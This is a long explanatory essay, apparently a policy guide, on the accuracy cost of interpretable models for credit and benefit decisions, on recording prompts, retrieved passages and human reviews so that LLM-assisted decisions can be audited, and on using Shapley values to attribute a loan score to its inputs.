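Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to the data with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the values. It predicted about as well as the complex models they tried, and it showed the asthma effect as a separate term that a doctor could question and remove. Testing accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same treatment.

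Rudin made the general argument that the trade-off is often a myth. She was writing about high-stakes decisions and "black box" models, meaning models that are too complicated to follow or that their owners keep secret. Her technical argument starts from Breiman's observation. Let *L(f)* be the error of a model *f*, and let *f\** be the most accurate model available. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good:

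*R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }*

Here *ε* is the extra error someone is willing to accept. Because data are limited, many models often fit them about equally well, so the set is large. If the set contains many different models, a simple function can probably approximate some of them closely, and that function would be both accurate and interpretable.

The argument makes it plausible, but not certain, that such a model exists, and finding one may be hard. Rudin acknowledges that finding the best short list of rules is computationally difficult, and that many organisations lack staff who can build interpretable models.

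Rudin's examples vary in strength. She compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of rearrest, with a list of three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences. The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret tool with more than 130 inputs, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks.

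A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, who competed, interpretable models predicted as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

### What recent comparisons found

Most recent comparisons use tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per input, like the lender's records. Many of them measure accuracy by AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one past borrower at random who repaid and one who defaulted. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher score to the one who repaid, with ties counting as half:

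*AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)*

Here *s₊* is the score of the borrower who repaid and *s₋* the score of the one who defaulted. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a model that always puts the pair in the right order gets 1.

In Selbæk and Hammer's study, complex models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the data and 0.883 for a simpler linear model. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the complex models would put about 917 in the right order and the additive model about 900. The difference is small as a share of all pairs, but the complex models would make about a sixth fewer ordering mistakes, 83 instead of 100.

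The 0.917 is an average over four kinds of complex model, so the best of them on each dataset may have done better. AUC applies only to predicting categories, which was the task in just eight of the 13 datasets, including wine quality and spam. For both reasons, 17 in 1,000 is not a general measure of the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model.

The study does help explain where the difference comes from. An additive model cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another, unless its designer adds terms for them. For example, a high income might matter much more for an applicant with large debts than for one with none. A complex model can use such patterns. But when Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt predictions from SHAP's curves alone, the AUC fell to 0.895, slightly below that of the additive model. Explaining a complex model through one curve per input therefore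 leaves out roughly the part that made it more accurate.

Additive models that allow a few interactions often match the accuracy of more complex models. The best known is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a curve for each input and can add small tables for selected pairs of inputs. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared it with other models on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest average AUC, 0.919, just ahead of two complex methods that combine many decision trees, both at 0.917. However, sixteen of the datasets were artificial, and the EBM's lead was clearer on those. The paper's own more compact models scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower than the leading three. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning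 models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 model runs, and found no strict trade-off for tabular data.

Newer models have since raised the accuracy that interpretable models have to match. Tabular foundation models learn from many tables in advance, then take labelled examples from a new table and predict further rows without being retrained. Eisenberg and colleagues tested two of them on four collections of datasets. The results table gives average accuracy, the share of cases in which a model picked the right category. CatBoost is a complex tree method, and TabICLv2 is the stronger of the two foundation models. TICL³ is the team's attempt to get similar accuracy from an interpretable model.

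| Collection | Datasets | EBM | CatBoost | TICL³ | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 77.9% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

The EBM was close to CatBoost on three of the collections but trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points. So the claim that interpretable models are about as accurate as other models was fairer against the tree methods of a few years ago than it is against the best models of 2026. But the test limited every model to 1,600 training rows, and the gap might be larger or smaller for a lender with records of 200,000 past loans.

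TICL³ cuts the gap to between 0.3 and 1.6 points, but it is interpretable in a weaker sense. For each new case, a foundation model picks out similar past cases, and TICL³ fits a simple formula using them. A person can follow the final formula and see what each input contributed, but not why the foundation model picked those past cases. An input with no weight in the formula may still have influenced which cases were picked.

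In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) present a method that makes every prediction a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. They report accuracy on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. In Eisenberg and colleagues' test, the better of two versions of the method trailed TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points. A lender using this method could tell a refused applicant which past borrowers she resembled, but not whether the resemblance came from her income or her debts.

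### Which interpretable model, and on which data

The answer also depends on which interpretable model is compared with the complex one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison of interpretable models so far, tested sixteen methods on 216 real-world tabular datasets. It shows how much interpretable models differ from one another, but because all sixteen methods were interpretable, it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model over a complex one.

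On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the methods ranked clearly. EBMs came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Linear models were near the bottom. When the task was to choose between two categories, such as "will repay" and "will default", EBMs had a slight edge, one old method did badly, and the rest were hard to rank. Billa and colleagues could not predict which method would do best from a dataset's size, balance or other properties, so they advise people with such tasks to train several models and compare them.

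In one comparison, a method that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about a hundred times as long to train as the ordinary method, for similar accuracy. A lender that retrains its model once a year could easily accept the longer training time.

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) gives examples of how much the choice matters. It uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms and weights every category equally. The complex model here is XGBoost, another tree method.

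| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (1,000 rows) | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Customers leaving (10,000 rows) | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Forest cover type (581,012 rows) | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |

On the credit data, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs, was almost as good as XGBoost. It was much worse at predicting which customers would leave, but switching to a decision tree closed about nine-tenths of the gap. A company that had tried only logistic regression would have blamed interpretability for a loss of accuracy that came from choosing the wrong interpretable model. For forest cover, the tree was still almost ten points behind XGBoost. This fits the view in *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) that more complex models can be more accurate when the real pattern is complicated and there are enough varied data to learn it.

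Elhadri and colleagues describe their own model, XNNTAB, as fully interpretable, and it scored 0.878 on forest cover. It turns a neural network's internal features into rules and adds up their weights. A forest cover prediction used about 115 of these features on average, compared with 19 for a credit prediction. A clerk could patiently check 19 rules, but few people would consider 115 rules an explanation.

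### Text and images

The benefit agency's problem is different, because its inputs are letters, payslips and medical reports. For simple tasks, people can turn text into a table. The spam dataset that Elhadri and colleagues used describes each email by 57 numbers, such as how often certain words appear and the length of the longest run of capital letters. Logistic regression scored 0.921 on it and XGBoost 0.957. But word counts won't show whether a doctor's letter supports a claim or whether two documents contradict each other. No points table can read a file as a large language model can, so requiring an interpretable model here would greatly reduce accuracy.

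The agency can reduce that loss of accuracy by splitting the task. The language model could extract facts, such as the date of the claim and the claimant's monthly income, and a short list of published rules could then turn the facts into a recommendation. The extraction would remain hard to interpret, but an official or the claimant could compare each extracted fact with the document it came from. This works for a deadline or an income limit, but less well when applying the rule requires judgment, such as deciding whether someone had "good reason" to miss an appointment.

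For images, Rudin concedes that deep neural networks brought major gains in accuracy and that interpretability is harder to define. A short list of important pixels would not help, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. She describes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, such a network might match its head and throat to those of known sparrows and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, so an explanation that cites them describes part of how it decides. But a neural network still computes the similarity, so a person who sees that two throats match may not know whether colour, texture or lighting made them match.

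### When a duty to explain rules a model out

The laws on automated decisions described earlier require an explanation but not an interpretable model, so a lender may use a neural network if it can explain the decisions accurately. If reliable tests can establish which factors drove the network's scores, the lender can meet this requirement without switching to a less accurate model.

If it can't, the duty does rule out the network, however well it predicts. The lender can then use its best interpretable model, so the most accuracy it can lose is the difference in accuracy between the two models. That difference would be very small on data like the credit dataset above, but large on data like the forest dataset.

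Rudin suggests going further than current law by banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. By design, this rule would not reduce accuracy, but someone would have to decide what counts as "equally well" and who has to look for the alternative. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A lender buying a scoring model could write this requirement into its contract without waiting for a law.

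### Whether proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, at least in medicine, proven accuracy should matter more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both drugs because experience and trials showed the drugs helped. Medicine has also had plenty of convincing explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. If a system nobody understands diagnoses a disease more reliably than one doctors can follow, London thinks insisting on the system they can follow would harm patients for the sake of a feeling of understanding.

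Grote (2023) replies that evidence about a model does not carry over to new settings the way evidence about a drug does. A controlled trial tests whether a drug causes an improvement, and human bodies are similar enough for the result to hold from one hospital to the next. A model's accuracy depends on patterns in the data that may not hold elsewhere. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had learned to detect the word "portable" in the images, which showed the type of machine and nothing about the patient's lungs. Such a model could test well in one hospital and fail in another with different equipment.

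London could answer that this calls for more testing in each hospital, not for explanations. That is partly right, since an interpretable model can also fail in a new hospital. But testing finds only the failures that occur in the test. In the pneumonia project, the only test that would have revealed the problem was to send patients with asthma home and see what happened, which was unnecessary because the researchers could read the model.

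The comparison with drugs is also weaker for loans and benefits than for medicine. A patient and her doctor both mostly want the right diagnosis. An applicant refused a loan may suspect that the lender has mixed her up with someone else, and knowing that the model is right 92% of the time will not help her find out. London's argument is a good reason to reject an explainable model that is much less accurate, but it does not help the applicant challenge a mistake.

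### Measuring the gap on one's own data

Published averages can help the lender decide which models to try, but it can only measure how much accuracy it would lose with an explainable model by testing on its own data. It should set aside its most recent loans for testing and train every model on older ones, because it will use the model on future applicants. It should also remove any input that reveals the outcome, such as a record of a debt-collection letter. Including that input would make every model look excellent, and the difference in accuracy between them would seem to disappear.

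For a fair comparison, the lender should tune a points table, a decision tree and an EBM as carefully as it tunes its best complex model. Billa and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a newer interpretable method beat the EBM. They attribute the difference to the limited settings that study tried, which did not let the EBM use interactions.

A team should decide how large a loss in accuracy it would accept before it looks at the results. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) set a margin of 0.005 in AUC in advance, or five pairs in 1,000, and tested whether an EBM for heart-disease screening was worse than its rivals by more than that. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, and the best rival, a foundation model, had 0.8440. Allowing for chance, the study ruled out a loss larger than the margin against every rival. The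 EBM scored all 88,413 people in the test in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes.

To run the same test, the lender calculates the difference in AUC between the two models on the same borrowers, along with a confidence interval, the range of differences that the data make plausible. If even the worst plausible difference is smaller than the margin, the interpretable model passes. If the interval is wide, the lender has too little data to tell and can't conclude that there is no gap.

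AUC does not measure how a model performs at the lender's chosen cut-off, so the lender should also compare the decisions each model would make there. Suppose each model would approve 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 350 of those approved by the network would default, compared with 371 of those approved by the points table. At an average loss of €3,000, the 21 extra defaults would cost €63,000. The lender can compare this with the cost of computing and checking explanations for the network, and of handling disputes over refusals that nobody can explain well. It should also count the reliable borrowers each model turns away, although it cannot do this fully from its records because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

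The gap may shrink further in everyday use. Rudin points out that if clerks type in 130 items and make a mistake in 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. A table with eight items would have far fewer errors, and an applicant could spot them herself. People can also improve a model they understand. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods she tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from using the results to find and correct errors in the data.

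If a large gap remains, the lender can examine the cases where the network was right and the points table was wrong. These cases may reveal an interaction, such as one between income and debts, that the lender can add to the table. Rudin's method for finding short rule lists adds a rule only if it reduces errors on the training data by at least the amount the designer set in advance, such as one percentage point.

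The benefit agency has no points table that could do the language model's job, so it needs a different comparison. It can give a sample of past claims to officials working alone, to officials who see the model's recommendation, and to a system that decides by applying fixed rules to facts the model extracts. Experienced reviewers who don't know how each decision was made can then count the wrong ones. If the officials working alone do about as well as those who see the recommendation, the agency has little reason to use a recommendation it would struggle to explain.

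## Recording inputs, sources and prompts when a decision is made

Whichever model they choose, the lender and the agency have to store the details of each decision when they make it, because some soon disappear. The agency's search may return different documents tomorrow, its engineers may rewrite the prompt next week, and the official who clicked "accept" will probably have forgotten the claim within a year. A claimant who appeals two years later needs the details as they were when the decision was made.

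### Deciding what to keep

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a decision process "reviewable" if the organisation keeps the technical and organisational records that others need to assess it. They took the idea from English administrative law, under which judges reviewing a public body's decision generally ask whether the body followed a proper process, and seldom whether it reached the right result. For example, an official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. For the benefit claim, a judge could check much of this by looking at which documents the model received, without understanding how the model works.

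Reviewability covers a system's whole life, from the decision to buy it to later audits. For each use of the system, Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording the model's inputs and outputs, its settings, the information shown to staff, the times, the software versions and anything unusual that happened. They insist on recording what actually happens because practice often differs from the written procedure. For example, an agency's rule that officials read every document is not evidence that a particular official read a particular document.

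Systems built on language models have more parts that can change. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model answered the customer, which prompt template and settings were active, and who had approved them. In many organisations, they write, these details are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads. They propose logging approvals alongside technical changes, so that an investigator can see who authorised a new prompt and when it took effect.

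### A sample record for the benefit claim

The record below is invented. The agency would store the full text of the prompts, passages and output, which the table only describes.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and time | Claim 48213, March 3, 2026, 10:14 | Which decision is this? |
| Model and settings | Name and dated version of the model, temperature 0, maximum length of reply | What produced the output, and could anyone run it again? |
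| System prompt | Version 14, full text | What were the agency's standing instructions? |
| User prompt | Full text as sent | What exactly did the model receive about this claim? |
| Document search | Search terms, the eight documents found, the three passed on | Why did the model get these documents and not others? |
| Retrieved passages | Payslip, version 1, complete; doctor's letter, version 2, characters 1 to 6,000 of 9,000; guidance on income limits, January 2026 edition, section 4 | Which evidence reached the model, and what did the software cut? |
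| Tool calls | Query to the tax database, which returned an income of €1,480 a month | Which facts came from other systems? |
| Raw output | Full text, recommending rejection because income is above the limit | What did the model recommend, before any software or person edited it? |
| Rule applied | Limit of €1,400 a month, or €1,700 for people with a long-term illness | Was the decision right under the rules? |
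| Human review | Official 207 saw the recommendation and a summary of the file, opened the case at 10:31:10 and accepted at 10:31:52 without changes | What did a person see, do and alter? |
| Decision | Rejection, with the text of the letter sent on March 4 | What did the agency tell the claimant? |

Suppose the claimant appeals, and an investigator opens the stored copy of the doctor's letter. On the last page, the doctor confirms a long-term illness. The higher limit therefore applied, the claimant's income was below it, and the rejection was wrong. The investigator can also see that the model never received the last third of the letter and that the official's screen showed only a summary. To find out whether the missing page would have changed the recommendation, the investigator would need to rerun the model with the full letter.

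The 42 seconds are weaker evidence than they seem, because the official might have read the letter on paper the day before. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs usually cover software events, such as inputs, outputs and errors, while many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system, check it and correct it. The agency could log which documents the official opened and ask for a short note on why they agreed. Officials with forty claims to clear in a day might paste in the same note each time, but anyone who compared the notes would learn something from that too.

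The lender's record can be much shorter because a scoring model has no prompts or retrieved documents. Besides the basic items mentioned earlier, the record should show where each of the applicant's figures came from and anything a loan officer did.

### Why a reference to the file is not enough

If the agency had stored only "doctor's letter, file 3", an investigator who opened file 3 would have found the complete letter. The investigator would naturally have concluded that the model's input mentioned the illness but that this had no effect on the decision.

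In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a tool that used language models to pick out US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel, which he labelled "munchable". ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts showed that the code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. In some cases the tool also used an outdated version of a contract and reported a misleadingly large value.

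One of the flagged contracts was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model returned "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract, but still recommended cancellation on the assumption that the contract was for administrative support. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. If the log held only the contract number and the recommendation, a reader would assume that the model had received this description and recommended cancellation despite it.

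ProPublica could determine the limit from the code because the same limit applied to every contract. Other systems trim documents to fit whatever space is left in the prompt. Their code alone would not show how much of a particular letter the model received, so the only reliable evidence is the text actually sent.

Nobody outside the VA could trace the human part of the process in the same way. Lavingia said no contract ended without human review, and the VA said its staff reviewed each decision several times. Many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. Without a record of what the reviewers saw and why they agreed, nobody can tell how many of those contracts the VA would have kept if the tool had not flagged them.

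Recording document versions also helps find other people affected by the same mistake. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes MATRIX, software that links each decision and task to the versions of the policies and facts behind it. In one test, a policy changed after the work was finished. Over three runs, redoing everything meant repeating 18 tasks, while MATRIX used the links to repeat only the 3 that depended on the change. Both approaches ended with up-to-date results. Salas wrote the small test cases himself, so the ratio doesn't show how much work a real office would save. If the agency finds an error in the January 2026 guidance, it can use links like these to look up the claims that used that edition instead of reopening them all.

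### Why running the model again may give a different answer

Even if an agency has kept the full prompt, it often cannot recreate a language model's output when someone asks for it.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually by a random draw that favours the likelier tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the result as

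*Y = D(P(· | S), R)*

Here *S* is everything the model receives, *P(· | S)* is the probabilities it computes from *S*, *D* is the procedure for picking tokens, and *R* is the state of the random number generator. If all of these stay the same, the output *Y* does too. If *R* differs, the software may pick a different token. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one early difference can change the rest of the reply.

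The agency can remove the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the likeliest token. The probabilities can still vary, however, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. The blogger msuiche gives an example in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

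Companies that run language models process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. Willison (2025) quotes an article in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab called this the main reason that nearly all such services give varying answers. According to msuiche, the company's researchers sent the same request to one model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. The test counted different texts, and many of the 80 may have meant the same thing. In a close case, though, how busy the service was could change a word early in the model's reasoning and lead to a different recommendation.

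Engineers can prevent this by rewriting the calculations so they always run in the same order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that systems built this way give identical outputs across repeated runs, whatever the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the average slowdown at 34.35% for SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. An agency can use this option if it runs the model on its own computers. Customers of a commercial service usually can't control how the company batches their requests, and the company may have retired the model by the time of an appeal.

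Hydari and Iqbal also point out that fixing the random numbers does not stop outside data from changing. The tax database may hold a corrected income by the time someone repeats the query, so a fair rerun has to use the stored answer of €1,480. The sample record includes it for this reason.

Rerunning the same input is still useful. If 49 out of 50 reruns recommend rejection, the original recommendation probably wasn't a fluke. If only 30 do, another run could easily have favoured the claimant, which an appeal body would want to know. The agency still has to store the original output, because none of the reruns is the text the official saw.

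### Showing that nobody has altered the record

In a dispute, the agency holds the main evidence about its own conduct, and the claimant may suspect that someone has altered it. Storing the records in a hash chain makes later changes detectable.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different code, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. In a chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself, its position and the previous entry's hash:

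*hᵢ = H(i, eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)*

Here *eᵢ* is the content of entry number *i*, *hᵢ₋₁* is the hash of the entry before it, and *H* is the hash function. For the benefit claim, with the codes shortened to four characters, it works like this:

1. The software logs the passages it sent to the model and computes the hash 7c1e.
2. It logs the model's output and computes a hash from that entry together with 7c1e, which gives b094.
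3. It logs the official's acceptance and computes a hash from that entry together with b094, which gives 52fa.

Suppose someone later edits the first entry to make it look as if the model received the whole letter. An auditor who recomputes the hash gets e3d8 instead of 7c1e, which reveals the change. The editor could replace the stored 7c1e with e3d8, but then the second entry's hash would no longer match, because it depends on 7c1e. To hide the edit, the editor would have to recompute every later hash in the chain as well.

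This protection takes very little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured 22.42 microseconds per event for a free library that works in this way, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding the event to an ordinary list. That is 93 times slower, but ten events for one claim would still take only about a fifth of a millisecond, far less than a typical call to a language model. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. The check also detected all 2,000 random alterations that Nakrani made by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries. Since the mathematics guarantees this, the test mainly shows that the code has no obvious bugs. The timings leave out document storage, security and the staff who answer requests, which would probably cost an agency far more than the computing.

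Anyone who controls the storage can still rewrite an entry and recompute the rest of the chain, as Nakrani acknowledges. They can also cut off the newest entries, because a shorter chain is still valid. The remedy is to store the latest hash where the agency cannot change it. Nakrani suggests an independent timestamping service, though the library does not yet include one. The agency could also print the latest hash on the rejection letter, giving the claimant a code that any unaltered copy of the chain must contain.

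### An unaltered record can still be false

A valid hash chain shows that the entries have not changed since the software wrote them, but not that they were true or complete to begin with. If the agency's software logs the doctor's whole letter but sends the model only the first 6,000 characters, the log is wrong from the start, even though every hash matches. To avoid this, the software should copy the prompt into the log as it sends it, after any trimming.

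Omissions are harder to rule out. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that an organisation can't use its own log to prove that it left nothing out. Someone else's records can help, such as any count of requests kept by the company that hosts the language model. If the agency has 4,000 decision records for a month and the company counted 4,210 requests, the agency should be able to explain the other 210. They may be harmless tests, or an official may have rerun awkward claims until the recommendation changed.

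Brandes mainly examines how much of a decision record a computer can check. He lists ten questions that a record should answer, including which rule applied, who had the authority to apply it and how to challenge the result. He then made 164 damaged versions of three invented records, each version with one defect. A check against a standard template caught every version that lacked a required field and none of the others. The template also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, its limits and the way to challenge the result were all blank. A complete, consistent but untrue record passed all the stricter checks he tried.

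Brandes also looked at records from an EU database in which online platforms give their reasons for restricting posts and accounts. The database's format covers four of his ten questions fully, two partly and four not at all, including how to challenge the decision. In 18 of 25 statements, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the first round of coding, which he then checked. But the results suggest that a platform can fill in the required fields and still tell readers little about the decision.

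People also behave differently when they know that others will read their records. Brandes describes a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which most of those who had noticed a change called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in flattering categories or falsified entries. This is a reason to capture records automatically rather than have staff fill in forms afterwards, at least for facts that software can observe.

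The agency could also have its software block any decision with an incomplete file. Salas tested a rule of this kind on invented files prepared separately from the rule. It blocked every incomplete file, but also every complete one. The software enforced the rule as written, but the rule was wrong for those files. An agency that wants such a block should first test it on old claims it knows are complete.

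### What the AI Act requires

Three provisions of the AI Act deal with logs. The EU postponed that part of the Act in July 2026, so for systems that assess creditworthiness or benefit claims, the provisions apply from December 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. As with Article 86, systems already in use may have a later deadline or be exempt.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes, none of which is explaining a decision to the person affected: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after selling it, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

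appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* page notes that the article lists what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those systems' logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. For a benefits system, the Act requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A claimant could argue that tracing a recommendation to reject requires the documents behind it, while a supplier could answer that times, outputs and errors are enough for monitoring. The agency can avoid this dispute by specifying in the contract which fields to record.

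Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires. An authority can demand a provider's logs under Article 21 if it gives reasons. None of these articles gives the claimant access to the logs.

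Each duty extends only to logs under the organisation's own control, so the records of a single benefit claim could be split among several organisations. The agency may have the record of the official's click, the software company may have the prompt and the retrieved passages, and a separate AI company may have the name of the exact model version. Article 25(4) requires the provider to agree in writing with its suppliers, including the company behind the model, on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. It does not cover the contract between the provider and the agency, so the agency has to negotiate its own right to the prompts and passages.

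### Six months, and the case for keeping records longer

A serious dispute can last much longer than six months. In CK's dispute over her phone contract, more than five years passed between her first court ruling, in October 2019, and the Court of Justice's judgment, which the Vienna court then still had to apply. If logs from before the 2019 ruling had been deleted after six months, they would have been gone for at least four years and ten months when the Court of Justice ruled. Few cases go to the EU's highest court, but a simpler one can easily last longer than six months. A claimant might take three months to find an adviser and another month to get a reply from the agency, then have to wait while an authority considers her complaint.

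By contrast, Article 18 of the Act requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, which covers the system's design, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Four years after a rejection, an authority might therefore be able to read how the system was supposed to work but find no record of what it did with this claim. Six months is only the minimum for keeping logs, however, and the period must suit the system's purpose. For a system that helps decide benefit claims, that arguably means keeping the logs at least until the time for appeals has run out.

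There are good reasons not to keep everything indefinitely. The sample record contains a claimant's medical details and income, and shows how quickly one official works. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could expose people if they leak and could attract law enforcement or surveillance programmes, with particular risks for marginalised or vulnerable people. The GDPR also forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. And if a log is huge and disordered, an investigator can find it almost as hard to establish the relevant facts as if there were no log.

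The agency can avoid some of this conflict by not making extra copies. The doctor's letter is already in the claim file, so the decision record can hold just the letter's hash and the range of characters the model received. Nakrani's library supports this approach. An investigator can then confirm that the archived letter is the one the software used. The agency cannot recover a deleted letter from its hash, so the claim file and the decision record need the same retention period.

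Keeping personal data outside the chain also makes it possible to delete the data later, whereas removing an entry from the chain would break the chain. Short pieces of data can be guessed from their hashes. For example, anyone could discover a monthly income by hashing every plausible amount until one matched. The software should therefore add a secret random number to the data before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data.

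A sensible policy for the agency would be to keep the full record until the appeal deadline has passed, and longer if anyone disputes the decision. It could then delete the personal details and keep the versions of the model, prompt and guidance. The claimant may still need the record after the agency no longer does, and the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to keep data they need for a legal claim. She can ask in time only if she knows the deletion date, so the agency should include it in the rejection letter.

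## Working out which inputs drove a score

To explain the refusal, the lender has to find out which of the applicant's figures kept her score of 530 below 600. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. The lender can also give a counterfactual explanation, such as the income that would have got her the loan. Both require running the model again with changed inputs, but they provide different information, and an applicant who mistakes one for the other can draw the wrong conclusion about what to do next.

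### The loan case in eight runs

An attribution requires someone to compare the applicant with. Suppose the lender picks a reference applicant who scores 640. The refused applicant matches the reference, including in income, except that her debt is high, she has missed a payment, and she has spent only a short time in her job. An analyst can run the model on the reference applicant's file with every combination of these three differences substituted in.

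| Differences switched in | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | Approve |
| Short time in job | 630 | Approve |
| High debt | 610 | Approve |
| Missed payment | 600 | Approve |
| High debt, short time in job | 600 | Approve |
| Missed payment, short time in job | 590 | Refuse |
| High debt, missed payment | 540 | Refuse |
| All three | 530 | Refuse |

On its own, high debt lowers the score by 30 points, a missed payment by 40 and a short time in the job by 10. These add up to 80, but the refused applicant is 110 points below the reference. The other 30 come from an interaction, because the model deducts them only from people who have both high debt and a missed payment. The table describes the model's behaviour in this case completely, but it doesn't determine whether those 30 points belong to the debt or to the missed payment.

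### Shapley values and SHAP

If the analyst switches in the debt before the missed payment, the debt lowers the score by 30 points and the missed payment lowers it by 70, because the interaction takes effect only when the missed payment is added. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers the score by 40 points and the debt by 60. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same difficulty with banks' financial forecasts. Switching the inputs in any order accounts exactly for the gap between two forecasts, but different orders generally split the gap differently.

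The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953, for the problem of dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. His method works out what each member adds in every possible order of joining and takes the average. Three inputs have six orders:

| Order of switching | High debt | Missed payment | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, payment, job | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Debt, job, payment | 30 | 70 | 10 |
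| Job, debt, payment | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Payment, debt, job | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Payment, job, debt | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Job, payment, debt | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| **Average** | **45** | **55** | **10** |

The missed payment therefore gets 55 points, the debt 45 and the job 10, which add up to 110. The general formula for the share of input *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

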